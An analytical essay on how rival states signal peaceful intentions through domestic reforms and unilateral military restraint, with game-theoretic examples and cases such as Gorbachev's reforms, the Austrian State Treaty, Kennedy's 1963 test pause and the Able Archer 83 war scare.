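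The earlier two-round example, where mutual cooperation was worth 1, being cheated cost 0.9 (*k*) and cheating brought a security-seeking state −0.1 (*L*), shows how much independence is enough. Suppose a security-seeking state is certain that its rival will defect in the first round. If its own choice is fully dependent, it gets −0.9 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If its choice is fully independent, the rival's defection does no harm, so it gets 1 by cooperating and −0.1 by defecting. For anything in between, a simple approach is to average the two cases, giving the independent one a weight of *β*:

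- If the state cooperates, it gets *β* − 0.9(1 − *β*).
- If it defects, it gets −0.1*β*.

Cooperation is better when *β* is above 0.45. In general, the threshold is *k*/(1 + *k* − *L*).

| Independence (*β*) | Security-seeking state cooperates | Security-seeking state defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | −0.07 |

The same formula gave the prior trust a state needs to cooperate in a single round. The two thresholds match because facing a rival that is certain to cheat, with a choice whose independence is 0.45, has the same value as facing a rival that has a 45 percent chance of cooperating, with a choice that is fully dependent. The threshold rises with the damage a cheat can do, from 0.31 when *k* is 0.5 to 0.65 when *k* is 2.

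Above the threshold, a security-seeking state will make the reform however little it trusts its rival, and it doesn't need to keep the reform small. This removes the upper limit on the first step, which caused most of the trouble with arms concessions. When prior trust was 0.1 and exploitation was worth 1.5, no arms concession could separate the two types of state. If both states instead had domestic choices with an independence of 0.7, any choice that mattered at least a quarter as much as the main agreement would separate them. An expansionist state would still make a smaller reform to deceive its rival, but it could no longer excuse refusing a large one by saying that it feared being cheated.

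Independence does not help when trust is high, because an expansionist state will still hide its aims so that it can cheat later.

### When one side has to go first

Rivals may not have equally safe ways to signal their intentions, especially when one is a democracy and the other is authoritarian. A country whose markets are already free cannot reassure anyone by freeing them. A democracy may therefore have mostly riskier signals available, such as arms cuts, while its authoritarian rival could change many domestic policies.

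In the model, an autocracy may make a reform even though it knows that the democracy will offer nothing in return and may take advantage. This happens when the democracy strongly distrusts the autocracy and has only dependent choices, while the autocracy has an independent one and trusts the democracy moderately. With an independence of 0.7, a security-seeking autocracy still gets 0.43 from the reform, compared with −0.07 without it. The democracy learns from the reform that the autocracy is probably security-seeking, and the two can cooperate on the main question.

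The autocracy needs some trust at the start because it learns nothing from the democracy's first response, since security-seeking and expansionist democracies would both hold back. In the example, the autocracy cooperates afterward only if it believes there is at least a 0.45 chance that the democracy is security-seeking. But if it believes that chance is very high, even an expansionist autocracy would make the reform, planning to cheat in the second round.

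### Which reforms say something about foreign policy

A safe reform can signal a government's foreign intentions only if peaceful and aggressive governments differ in how likely they are to make it. A new speed limit, for example, gives other states no information about those intentions. Most domestic policies are less closely correlated with foreign intentions than arms cuts, which directly reduce a state's ability to fight.

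Domestic policy can be evidence of foreign intentions even if the link between them is imperfect. Suppose 60 percent of security-seeking governments and 20 percent of expansionist ones would release their political prisoners. A receiver whose trust was 0.1 before a release would raise it to 0.25. That is still too low for cooperation on the main question, but if both sides reached 0.25, an arms agreement with stakes between about 0.47 and 0.63 would separate the two types of government. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus expect domestic and foreign signals to work together, with reforms making the first arms agreement possible.

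A domestic policy can reveal foreign intentions if it suggests that a government wants to cooperate with a particular foreign government. Liberal reforms are only one kind of policy that can do this. During the Cold War, American officials took the repression of local Communists as a sign that a dictator would side with Washington. If Turkey gave Islam a larger role in public life, European governments might trust it less and Islamist governments might trust it more. A law that restrains a country's own AI developers could also signal a wish to cooperate if a government bent on dominance would refuse to pass it.

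Domestic reforms can indicate a state's intentions toward one country without indicating its intentions toward others. China adopted market reforms in December 1978, opened full diplomatic relations with the United States in January 1979 and invaded Vietnam in February. Americans would have been right to take the reforms as a sign that China wanted to work with the United States, but a Vietnamese official who took them as a sign of peaceful intentions would have been badly mistaken.

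### Gorbachev's reforms as the West saw them

Trust between Washington and Moscow was very low when Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Reagan's officials believed that the Soviet Union had broken every arms agreement it had signed. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on defense, but cutting forces alone would have alarmed his generals and could have damaged Soviet prestige.

Gorbachev had more freedom at home. In December 1986 he allowed Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, to return to Moscow from internal exile. About 1,000 Soviet Jews received exit visas that year, and the number rose many times over by 1988, which the CIA called "remarkable". Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, invited George Shultz, the US secretary of state, to submit a list of people who wanted to leave. Under glasnost, the policy of openness, censors approved *Repentance*, a film critical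 of Stalin, and the press grew much freer. Perestroika, the economic reform, legalized some private business. Soviet leaders expected glasnost to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and these benefits did not depend much on the West.

Sakharov's release was especially informative because letting him speak again meant tolerating criticism of Soviet aggression. The Soviet government had exiled him in January 1980 after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. Shultz wrote in his memoirs that the release impressed some of Gorbachev's strongest skeptics. Jack Matlock, Reagan's chief adviser on the Soviet Union and later ambassador in Moscow, thought Shevardnadze's change of attitude toward human rights probably did more than anything else to convince Shultz that he and Shevardnadze had compatible goals.

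Matlock clearly connects domestic and foreign policy, but he published his account in 2004, when he knew the outcome. Documents from the time are less explicit. In 1987 Shultz reported from Moscow that "the Soviet Union is changing", but he was trying to interest Reagan in a summit. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wrote to Reagan that year that the West should encourage Gorbachev, especially his efforts to create a more open society, but one can want a rival to become more open without yet trusting its foreign policy. Journalists who covered her meeting with Gorbachev in late 1987 came closer to recording this connection. They reported that she treated perestroika and glasnost as signs of a determination that promised progress in arms talks too.

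After signing the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in Washington in December 1987, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Americans were intensely interested in perestroika and that the "image of the enemy" was starting to crumble. He also grew more confident in the West because it encouraged his reforms. Shultz, a trained economist, talked with him at length about the Soviet economy, and Gorbachev and his advisers began to think that even Reagan's government wanted to help them.

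Kydd treats the missile treaty as the first important costly signal. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus accept that it mattered but argue that domestic reforms prepared the way. The order of events only partly supports them, because the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors check military activities on its territory at a conference in Stockholm in September 1986, three months before Sakharov's release. Western officials saw domestic and military changes at almost the same time, so the record cannot show how much either would have achieved alone.

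Many skeptics also remained unconvinced until after the treaty. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst recalled that until late 1988, people could still argue that the country would drift back to a Brezhnev-style system. He attributed the change in the debate to that summer's party conference, which approved competitive local elections, and to Gorbachev's removal of leading conservatives in September. Even in March 1989, *Gorbachev and Glasnost*, a Cato Institute paper (Magstadt 1989), described Western observers as puzzled about Gorbachev's motives.

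### South Korea after the 1961 coup

In South Korea, repression reassured the United States. Army officers led by Park Chung-hee overthrew the elected government in May 1961. Park had past Communist ties, and American intelligence analysts wrote that he might be a long-term Communist agent or might change sides again. American officials in Seoul disavowed the coup, and Washington decided to wait and see.

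Park's government suppressed suspected Communists and pushed through economic and administrative reforms. It had little doubt that the United States would support a firmly anti-Communist government, but it knew that Washington did not yet trust it. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus see this as the one-sided case in their model. Recognition and aid would be an embarrassing waste for Washington if Park turned out to be a Communist. Park wanted to suppress the left and modernize the country anyway, so he could act first.

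The American records are clearer here than in the Soviet case. In October 1961 Samuel Berger, the US ambassador, reported that the new government was energetic, had become much more vigilant against Communist subversion and offered "much hope". President Kennedy received Park at the White House in November. South Korea later sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam. Berger was also impressed by how well the government might use American aid, so some of his enthusiasm was about its competence.

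Park's choices were probably less independent than this account suggests. South Korea relied heavily on American money and troops, so he had a strong reason to do what Washington wanted even if he did not share its aims. The two countries were also allies. The case shows that illiberal policies can lead officials to trust a foreign government, but it is weak evidence about how armed rivals would behave.

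This case also shows that a ruler's signal to a foreign government may harm the ruler's own citizens. In December 1961 Park's government hanged Cho Yong-su, the publisher of a left-leaning newspaper, for allegedly aiding North Korea. A South Korean court cleared him in 2008. If a foreign patron rewards repression, a ruler has a reason to find more enemies to repress.

### Reasons to doubt a reform

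A ruler who reforms for domestic reasons can still reassure a rival, because a reform he would have made anyway is less likely to be a show for foreigners. But the reform is less reassuring if an expansionist ruler would have the same domestic reasons to make it. An American planner in 1987 could reasonably have feared that perestroika would give the Soviet Union a stronger economy and, in time, a stronger army. Sakharov's release was harder to explain as an attempt to strengthen either.

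Reforms can also be easy to reverse. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, a record at the time. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and by the mid-1980s emigration had fallen to around 1,000 a year. Emigration was also less independent of foreign policy than it looked. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, a 1974 American law, denied normal trade terms to Communist countries that restricted emigration, so Moscow could hope to gain something by letting people leave. A change in the law or a purge of officials who oppose reform is better evidence of a government's intentions than a rise in emigration, which the government can reverse the next year.

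A rival may also read a reform as weakness. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) gave people randomly varied descriptions of a leader's past and asked how likely the leader was to stand firm in an international crisis. Violently suppressing protests strengthened a leader's reputation for resolve as much as having fought in an earlier crisis. In a second experiment, domestic choices also mattered, but each mattered less than conduct in a crisis. By the same reasoning, a leader who compromises with protesters may look peaceful but easier to push around. Reagan gained a reputation for toughness when he fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981. That may have helped him later, because people were unlikely to mistake his willingness to negotiate for timidity.

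Autocrats have a more basic reason to hesitate, which is that liberalizing could remove them from power. Gorbachev's reforms weakened the party's control, and by the end of 1991 he had lost office and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Chinese Communist leaders have treated his fall as a warning. They would see political liberalization in China as a danger to their rule even if Washington could do little to exploit it.

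### What ordinary politics reveals

Democracies may reveal their intentions through ordinary domestic politics, without making any special gesture. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), Kydd argued that peaceful states can usually make themselves known and that open democracies do so most easily. Their politicians argue about foreign policy in public, their legislatures vote on military budgets, and foreigners can read the newspapers. He also thought a government's ideology and treatment of minorities were evidence of its aims abroad. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2026) extend this idea to autocracies by focusing on single decisions that foreigners can see even if they cannot follow the debate behind them.

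Kydd's argument works best between two democracies, whose officials know how to read each other's politics. In a mixed pair such as the United States and China, Beijing can follow American politics far more closely than Washington can follow debates inside the Chinese leadership, but it also hears every senator who calls for the end of Communist rule. Openness reveals hostility as readily as goodwill, and it reveals little about secret policy, such as Washington's covert attempts at regime change during the Cold War. Even with complete access to the American press, a Chinese analyst would still have to decide which voices will matter after the next election.

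## Starting with unilateral restraint

A state can try to reassure a rival by giving up a weapon or a military option on its own. Such unilateral restraint can address the weapons the rival fears most, which freeing dissidents or loosening censorship does not. Governments usually deal with those weapons through treaties, but talks can take years, and each side may wait for the other to concede first. Unilateral restraint is quicker, and the state can choose a step that suits its own forces, but the rival may take the concession and offer nothing back.

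### Osgood's procedure

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a procedure for taking such steps. He called it GRIT, usually spelled out as graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, and described it as "an arms race in reverse". His rules, many of which the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted, amount to the following:

1. Choose a step that carries little risk, and keep enough forces to retaliate against a nuclear attack and resist a conventional one.
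2. Announce it publicly beforehand as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond in some form.
3. Carry it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
4. Keep taking steps for a considerable time, in different fields and places, even if the rival does not respond or trouble breaks out elsewhere.
5. Take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

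The procedure's weakness is that an expansionist state can copy the small steps. Suppose a receiver's prior trust, the probability it assigns to the other state being security-seeking, is 0.1, and that every security-seeking state and 90 percent of expansionist ones would take a certain small step. That step would raise trust only to 0.11, and ten such steps would raise it to 0.24 at best. A single large step that every security-seeking state but only 10 percent of expansionist ones would take would raise trust to 0.53.

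*Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood 2021) describes a related objection from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures a rival who reciprocates small steps will be trustworthy when the stakes, and the temptation to cheat, are higher. Osgood himself put much more emphasis in 1980 on protecting the sender from a rival that cheats. Still, small steps do little harm if they fail, and they can lead to steps large enough to be informative.

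### The Soviet withdrawal from Austria

The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France had occupied Austria since 1945, and for years the Soviets held up a treaty to end the occupation. In February 1955 they unexpectedly signaled they were willing to settle. According to the Austria volume of Country Studies, a Library of Congress reference series, four days of talks in Moscow that April produced a draft treaty that assumed Austria would be permanently neutral. The four powers and Austria signed the State Treaty on May 15, and the last occupying troops left in October.

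Moscow withdrew some 40,000 troops and gave up its hold on eastern Austria, including oil fields and factories, for which Austria paid compensation. It also lost its legal grounds for keeping troops in Hungary and Romania, where they protected supply lines to Austria. That loss was small, because both countries had joined the Warsaw Pact, the new Soviet military alliance, on May 14.

An expansionist Soviet Union would have lost a forward base and any chance of turning eastern Austria into another East Germany. But it would also have gained, because Western troops had to leave too, and neutral Austria and Switzerland together separated NATO's forces in West Germany from those in Italy. Western governments accepted the draft grudgingly because they feared it would become a model for a neutral Germany. They also objected to a proposal that the four powers guarantee Austria's neutrality, which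 might have given Moscow an excuse to intervene, and Moscow dropped the proposal.

President Eisenhower had made the concession easier to interpret in April 1953, a month after Stalin's death, when he named a Soviet signature on an Austrian treaty as one of the acts that would show sincere intent. This mattered at a time when, as Deborah Larson writes in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987), many thought it unthinkable that the superpowers had any common interests. Once Moscow had signed, Eisenhower could less easily refuse to meet Soviet leaders, and he met them at Geneva in July 1955. Dulles, however, credited the treaty to Western firmness.

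The withdrawal was good evidence that Moscow would accept a settlement in Austria, but weak evidence about its plans elsewhere. In November 1956, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in neighboring Hungary.

### Kennedy's speech and test pause

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union in a speech at American University. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. By June 20 the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, and on August 5 they and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

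Kennedy gave up very little by offering to stop atmospheric tests. The United States had carried out a long series of them in 1962, could go on testing underground, and could resume atmospheric tests as soon as anyone else did. A president who wanted to dominate the Soviet Union could have made the same offer. Khrushchev did not give up much more in his reply, because missiles were already replacing bombers.

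By Kydd's logic, such low-risk steps should have revealed little about either side's motives. They probably worked because the missile crisis had just frightened both governments and both already wanted an agreement. A low-risk gesture can start a negotiation that both sides want, even if it cannot convince a rival that doubts the sender's aims.

In passages from *The Kennedy Experiment* quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni explains that the exchange stalled that autumn because public hopes were running too high, West Germany and other allies objected, and an American election was approaching. Moscow had also begun to offer its own initiatives. Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood, and it risked losing control of the pace. A democracy that starts such an exchange therefore has to prepare its voters and allies for the rival's response as well as for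 its own first step.

It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bidgood counts him among the presidents who used GRIT, and Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, recalled that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bundy also recalled that he first heard of GRIT only many years later.

### Gorbachev's military steps

Gorbachev, a dove with no voters to answer to, as Goldfien points out, went much further than Khrushchev or Kennedy.

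| Date | Soviet step | American response |
|---|---|---|
| August 1985 to February 1987 | Stopped testing nuclear weapons | Carried out more than 20 tests |
| December 1987 | Signed the INF Treaty, under which it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 | Signed the treaty |
| May 1988 to February 1989 | Withdrew about 100,000 troops from Afghanistan | Kept arming the Afghan rebels |
| December 1988 | Announced cuts of 500,000 troops, 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft within two years | Spent the first months of 1989 reviewing its policy |
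| 1989 | Let Communist governments fall across Eastern Europe | Offered economic cooperation at the Malta summit in December |
| 1990 to 1991 | Withdrew 73,500 troops from Czechoslovakia and about 50,000 from Hungary, and agreed to leave Germany by the end of 1994 | Signed a treaty setting equal limits on heavy weapons in Europe |

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests failed to impress the Reagan administration. Gorbachev first proposed a joint halt in a letter to Reagan in June 1985. On July 28 he wrote that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own from August 6 until January 1, 1986, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the moratorium in January, May and August 1986 and in January 1987, and ended it only after an American test that February.

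*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes why Reagan's officials dismissed the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. The United States was in the middle of a nuclear modernization program begun in 1981, while the Soviet program had slowed. Some officials also believed that Moscow had conducted unusually many tests just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up. If he was right, even an expansionist Soviet Union would have lost little by stopping.

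American officials also suspected that the moratorium was meant to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defense. A Soviet paper from 1986 gives this some support, describing how limits on testing could constrain American work on space weapons. The moratorium had no provisions for verification, and officials remembered that Khrushchev had begun one in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later.

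Gorbachev also made the moratorium public one day after writing to Reagan, which the White House took as a sign that he wanted publicity more than an agreement. Washington then did much the same when it hurried out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. TASS, the Soviet news agency, called the offer a distraction.

The moratorium may have been harder for Gorbachev than Washington assumed. According to an analysis in the Reagan Library's files, he mentioned letters from Soviet citizens who feared it would endanger the country. The day after he announced an extension, party officials called in media representatives and assigned them to promote it. The analysis presents this as evidence that the decision was controversial, although a leader can also cite worried letters to make a concession look like a greater sacrifice.

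The INF Treaty required further Soviet concessions. National Security Archive (2019) documents show that in February 1987 Moscow dropped its demand that a deal on intermediate-range missiles be tied to agreements on strategic weapons and missile defense. It later agreed to scrap its newly deployed SS-23 missile. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in total, according to Brookings (2016). *The INF Treaty*, an article written at the time, reported that the Soviet Union would give up nearly four times as many warheads as the United States.

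An expansionist Soviet Union would have lost its best missiles for threatening Western Europe and had to let American inspectors into its missile bases. But it could still have hit the same cities with longer-range missiles, and it would have kept its large tank army. It would also have got rid of the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

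British leaders welcomed the treaty but wanted more evidence. The next day, the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament that lasting confidence needed more respect for human rights and an early Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan (Hansard, 1987). In an interview published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Thatcher called the steps needed to get the troops out "the acid test". As with Austria, Western leaders had said in advance what evidence they wanted. But leaving Afghanistan also ended a losing war, so an expansionist government might have done it too.

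In a speech to the United Nations on December 7, 1988, Gorbachev announced cuts to the forces the West feared most. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. Units trained to land behind enemy lines or force river crossings would also withdraw. These forces were far more necessary for invading Western Europe than for defending Soviet territory. Gorbachev did not make the cuts conditional on Western ones.

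Even this did not convince everyone. In January 1989, Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said on television that the Cold War was not over. Gorbachev had announced the cuts, but his army had not yet carried them out. The doubts became much harder to defend later that year, when he let Communist governments fall in countries where his predecessors had used force to keep them in power.

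Kydd's model explains why the later steps did more to change minds. A government planning to attack Western Europe could have stopped nuclear tests and lost almost nothing, and it could have given up its intermediate-range missiles at a moderate loss. But disbanding its forward tank divisions would have weakened the attack, and letting Eastern Europe go would have meant losing the territory it planned to attack from.

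Giving up Eastern Europe also exposed a peaceful Soviet Union to more danger, so Gorbachev had to believe that the West would not take advantage. Forsberg (1999) argues in *Power, interests and trust* that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust. Gorbachev still kept thousands of nuclear warheads, which would have deterred an attack even if his trust had been misplaced. This was consistent with Osgood's rule about keeping the means of defense.

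### Did decline or pressure force the cuts?

Scholars disagree about how much a strategy of reassurance explains these steps. Collins (1998), in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War*, asks whether Gorbachev used Osgood's method and whether it helped end the conflict. A reply, *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), accepts that GRIT played a role in how the military conflict ended, but adds that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat.

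If the Soviet Union could no longer afford its army, an expansionist government might have cut it too, so the cuts would have been weaker evidence of Gorbachev's aims. Suppose a rival's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to a government being security-seeking, starts at 0.3. Suppose also that in a healthy economy, 60 percent of security-seeking governments and 5 percent of expansionist ones would make a large cut. A cut then raises trust to 0.84. If a failing economy increases those shares to 90 percent and 60 percent, a cut raises trust only to 0.39.

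A poor state is less able to attack, which is reassuring whatever its aims, but only until it recovers. Western governments therefore still needed to know whether the Soviet Union would return to its old policy if its economy improved.

Economic decline explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less, but it is a weaker explanation of what he cut. The test moratorium saved little money. He could have saved money and kept the threat to the West by disbanding units deep inside the Soviet Union and leaving the tank divisions in East Germany. Even if he had to cut something, his choice to cut the forces best placed for an attack was therefore informative about his intentions. This argument is weaker for the withdrawal from Eastern Europe, because Moscow subsidized its allies there and holding them by force would have been expensive.

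The other explanation is that Western pressure worked. A White House statement from December 1988 called the INF Treaty a direct result of Reagan's steadfast commitment to real arms reductions (Reagan Library, 1988). In 1981 he had proposed eliminating the missiles, and in 1983 NATO began deploying its own, which Moscow could then bargain to have removed. If pressure produced the treaty, it is weaker evidence of peaceful aims, because an expansionist government might have accepted the same trade.

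Pressure explains the later steps less well. The defense funding Congress approved had been falling since 1985, adjusted for inflation, yet Soviet concessions grew larger. No agreement required the cuts of December 1988, and the United States did not match them. A defender of the pressure theory could reply that years of competition had already worn the Soviet Union down, but that reply largely repeats the economic explanation.

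Most plausibly, Soviet decline and Western pressure gave Gorbachev strong reasons to retreat, while the way he retreated showed that he did not intend to attack. Western officials were right to be cautious about steps he might have taken out of necessity, but they had less reason for doubt once he gave up things an aggressor would have kept.

### What the sender has to decide

Timing affects how large a step looks to the rival. Bidgood and Revill advise states to act when they and their rivals are at similar stages of modernizing their weapons. If a state stops just after finishing its own program, its rival may complain, as Reagan did in 1985, that it is being asked to stay behind.

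A step that is hard to reverse is more convincing, but also more dangerous if the sender has misjudged its rival. An army can bring stored tanks back within weeks, but it can't bring them back if it has melted them down. As a middle course, a state can disband units but keep their equipment under foreign observation. It could still rearm, but this would take time and the rival would see it.

The sender also has to decide whether to tell the rival before the public. Osgood wanted initiatives to be unpredictable until they were publicly announced, but Bidgood and Revill recommend discussing them privately beforehand, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss them as propaganda. Before announcing large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons in September 1991, President George H. W. Bush sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. Gorbachev soon announced cuts of his own. Bidgood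 and Revill caution that the two men's good relationship and the size of the cuts may explain his response as well as the private notice does.

Even a visible step may not convince a military that expects deceit. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought had little military value. The United States destroyed its stocks, converted its facilities and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one. The gesture helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but a Russian expert later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them. After signing the convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program.

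How long a state should continue unreciprocated restraint depends on what it can infer from its rival's failure to reciprocate. A frightened, security-seeking state may hold back for the same reasons as an expansionist one, so Gorbachev would have been wrong to conclude from 20 American nuclear tests during his moratorium that Washington meant to attack him. The moratorium helped put testing limits back on the agenda, and in 1988 the two countries measured each other's tests in a joint experiment. By then Gorbachev had stopped waiting for Washington to copy him and was taking steps that addressed its objections.

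A sender can make a long wait safer by saying at the start how long the restraint will last and what would end it. Gorbachev set an end date for his nuclear test moratorium and renewed it publicly. In 1985, American officials still distrusted Soviet promises partly because Khrushchev had suddenly resumed testing in 1961.

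## The 1983 war scare and how to avoid false alarms

Military exercises can also worsen the security dilemma, because a rehearsal for war can look to a rival like preparation for an attack. In November 1983, NATO staffs practiced launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland responded by arming some of their aircraft. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought an attack was coming.

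### Operation RYaN

Many Soviet commanders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and by the early 1980s they had technical reasons to fear another. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes these reasons. Soviet radars and satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II, which NATO was about to deploy in West Germany, would give Moscow only about eight. American figures put the missile's range at 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 km. Probably no more than three politicians could authorize a nuclear response, and one of them, General Secretary Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill by the autumn of 1983.

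In 1981 the KGB, then headed by Andropov, told its officers abroad to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB called the effort RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It also worked on a computer model meant to measure the balance of power between the two countries and warn when the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt Washington to strike.

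In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Simon Miles (2020) used East German, Czechoslovak and other archives to reconstruct what the agents looked for. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a preliminary list of indicators. A version from late 1984 included unusually full parking lots at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly, protective suits for troops, large blood drives, museums moving their collections to safety and the mass slaughter of livestock. Most of these can have innocent causes. The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services were still arguing about the list in autumn 1983 and did not settle on its 292 items until 1986.

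### The tensions of 1981 to 1983

American forces were meanwhile probing Soviet defenses. According to a 1997 study by Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, US bombers and fighters began flying toward Soviet borders in early 1981 and turning away at the last moment. Later that year, 83 allied ships slipped undetected through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In April 1983, during a large exercise in the North Pacific, American carrier aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kuril chain. Such operations showed the United States how Soviet defenses would react, which it would also have wanted to know before an attack.

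Reagan's speeches further alarmed rulers who already feared that the West wanted to bring down their system. In June 1982 he told the British Parliament that freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the "ash-heap of history". In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. Warsaw Pact analysts worried that accurate new American missiles could destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike, and that the planned defense could then stop the rest.

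On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people aboard. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German allies that everything had pointed to a spy plane. Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity. In October, US troops invaded Grenada and overthrew its communist government. NATO's first Pershing II and cruise missiles were due in Europe within weeks.

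### What Able Archer 83 rehearsed

Every autumn NATO held a series of exercises called Autumn Forge, for which thousands of troops crossed from the United States to Europe. The series ended with Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which headquarters staffs exchanged the messages they would send in a war while most troops stayed where they were. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and then West Germany, where they use chemical weapons. NATO responds with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on East European cities. When the strikes fail to stop the advance, NATO launches an all-out nuclear attack.

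The exercise was an annual event, but NATO changed several things in 1983. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, reproduces a British summary from March 1984 that lists them:

- NATO had substantially revised its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war.
- Headquarters sent more messages to the units below them.
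- In earlier years, the imaginary forces had been on general alert from the start. In 1983 they moved up from normal readiness through each stage of alert, as real forces would before a war.

The Advisory Board also learned that some American aircraft had practiced nuclear procedures and taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

According to Miles, the National Security Council knew that Moscow was nervous, so as a precaution it kept Reagan, Vice President Bush, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO's supreme commander out of the exercise. Their absence was meant to show that it was only a rehearsal, but this could reassure only Soviet observers who knew they were absent.

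Even the exercise's dates are uncertain. The British summary gives November 2 to 11, while Miles gives November 7 to 11. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter correcting an earlier historian, cites a US Air Force report to dispute the longer range. The difference may come from messages sent before the main exercise that raised the imaginary forces to general alert. If so, Soviet listeners could have heard NATO's simulated preparations for war several days before the staffs began to practice fighting it.

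### The Soviet alert

The most detailed evidence of what Soviet forces did comes from Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. In January 1989, shortly before retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he wrote a memorandum about the exercise. The State Department (2021) published the text in its official history of American foreign policy, but later removed it. An appeals court had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original, but did not rule on whether the memorandum was accurate.

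Perroots described intercepted Soviet orders that put fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert on the evening of November 2. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order covered the whole force, that meant at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, which suggested to Perroots's analysts that it was loading weapons it had never carried. A later American intelligence report said that the Soviet air army in Poland was also on alert, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

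Soviet air units facing central Europe also stopped flying. The United States did not recognize the pause at first because it coincided with a weekend and then the November 7 holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution. Around November 9, photographs showed armed fighter aircraft at a base in East Germany. The Advisory Board found that Soviet reconnaissance and intelligence demands had also increased. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* reports that the board counted 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.

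The alert did not extend to all Soviet nuclear forces. CIA and warning officials who replied to Perroots wrote that no other Soviet strategic forces adopted such a posture. Miles reports that some missile bases raised their readiness but stayed well below the level required for war.

When Perroots saw the first report, on November 5, the American commander asked him whether to raise the alert level of real US aircraft. Perroots advised him to wait because there was too little evidence. The report about Poland arrived only in December. Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known everything at the time.

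### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

American intelligence first answered this question in formal estimates in May and August 1984. Both stated strongly that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The analysts treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda, intended mainly to turn Western publics against the new missiles. They noted that only selected air units had gone on alert and that the Soviet Union had not made the wider preparations they would expect before a war.

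Between the two estimates, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a memorandum that took the danger more seriously. The Soviet Union had kept military trucks away from the harvest, converted tractor plants to make tanks and lengthened some soldiers' service. Casey argued that these measures were too costly to be bluster, and so made Soviet expressions of concern more believable. This is the logic of a costly signal, although Moscow may not have intended to send one. But Washington could not infer Moscow's motive from the cost of the measures. Moscow might have feared an attack or been preparing one. The officials who answered Perroots in 1989 suggested that Andropov might also have offered the army more resources in return for its support.

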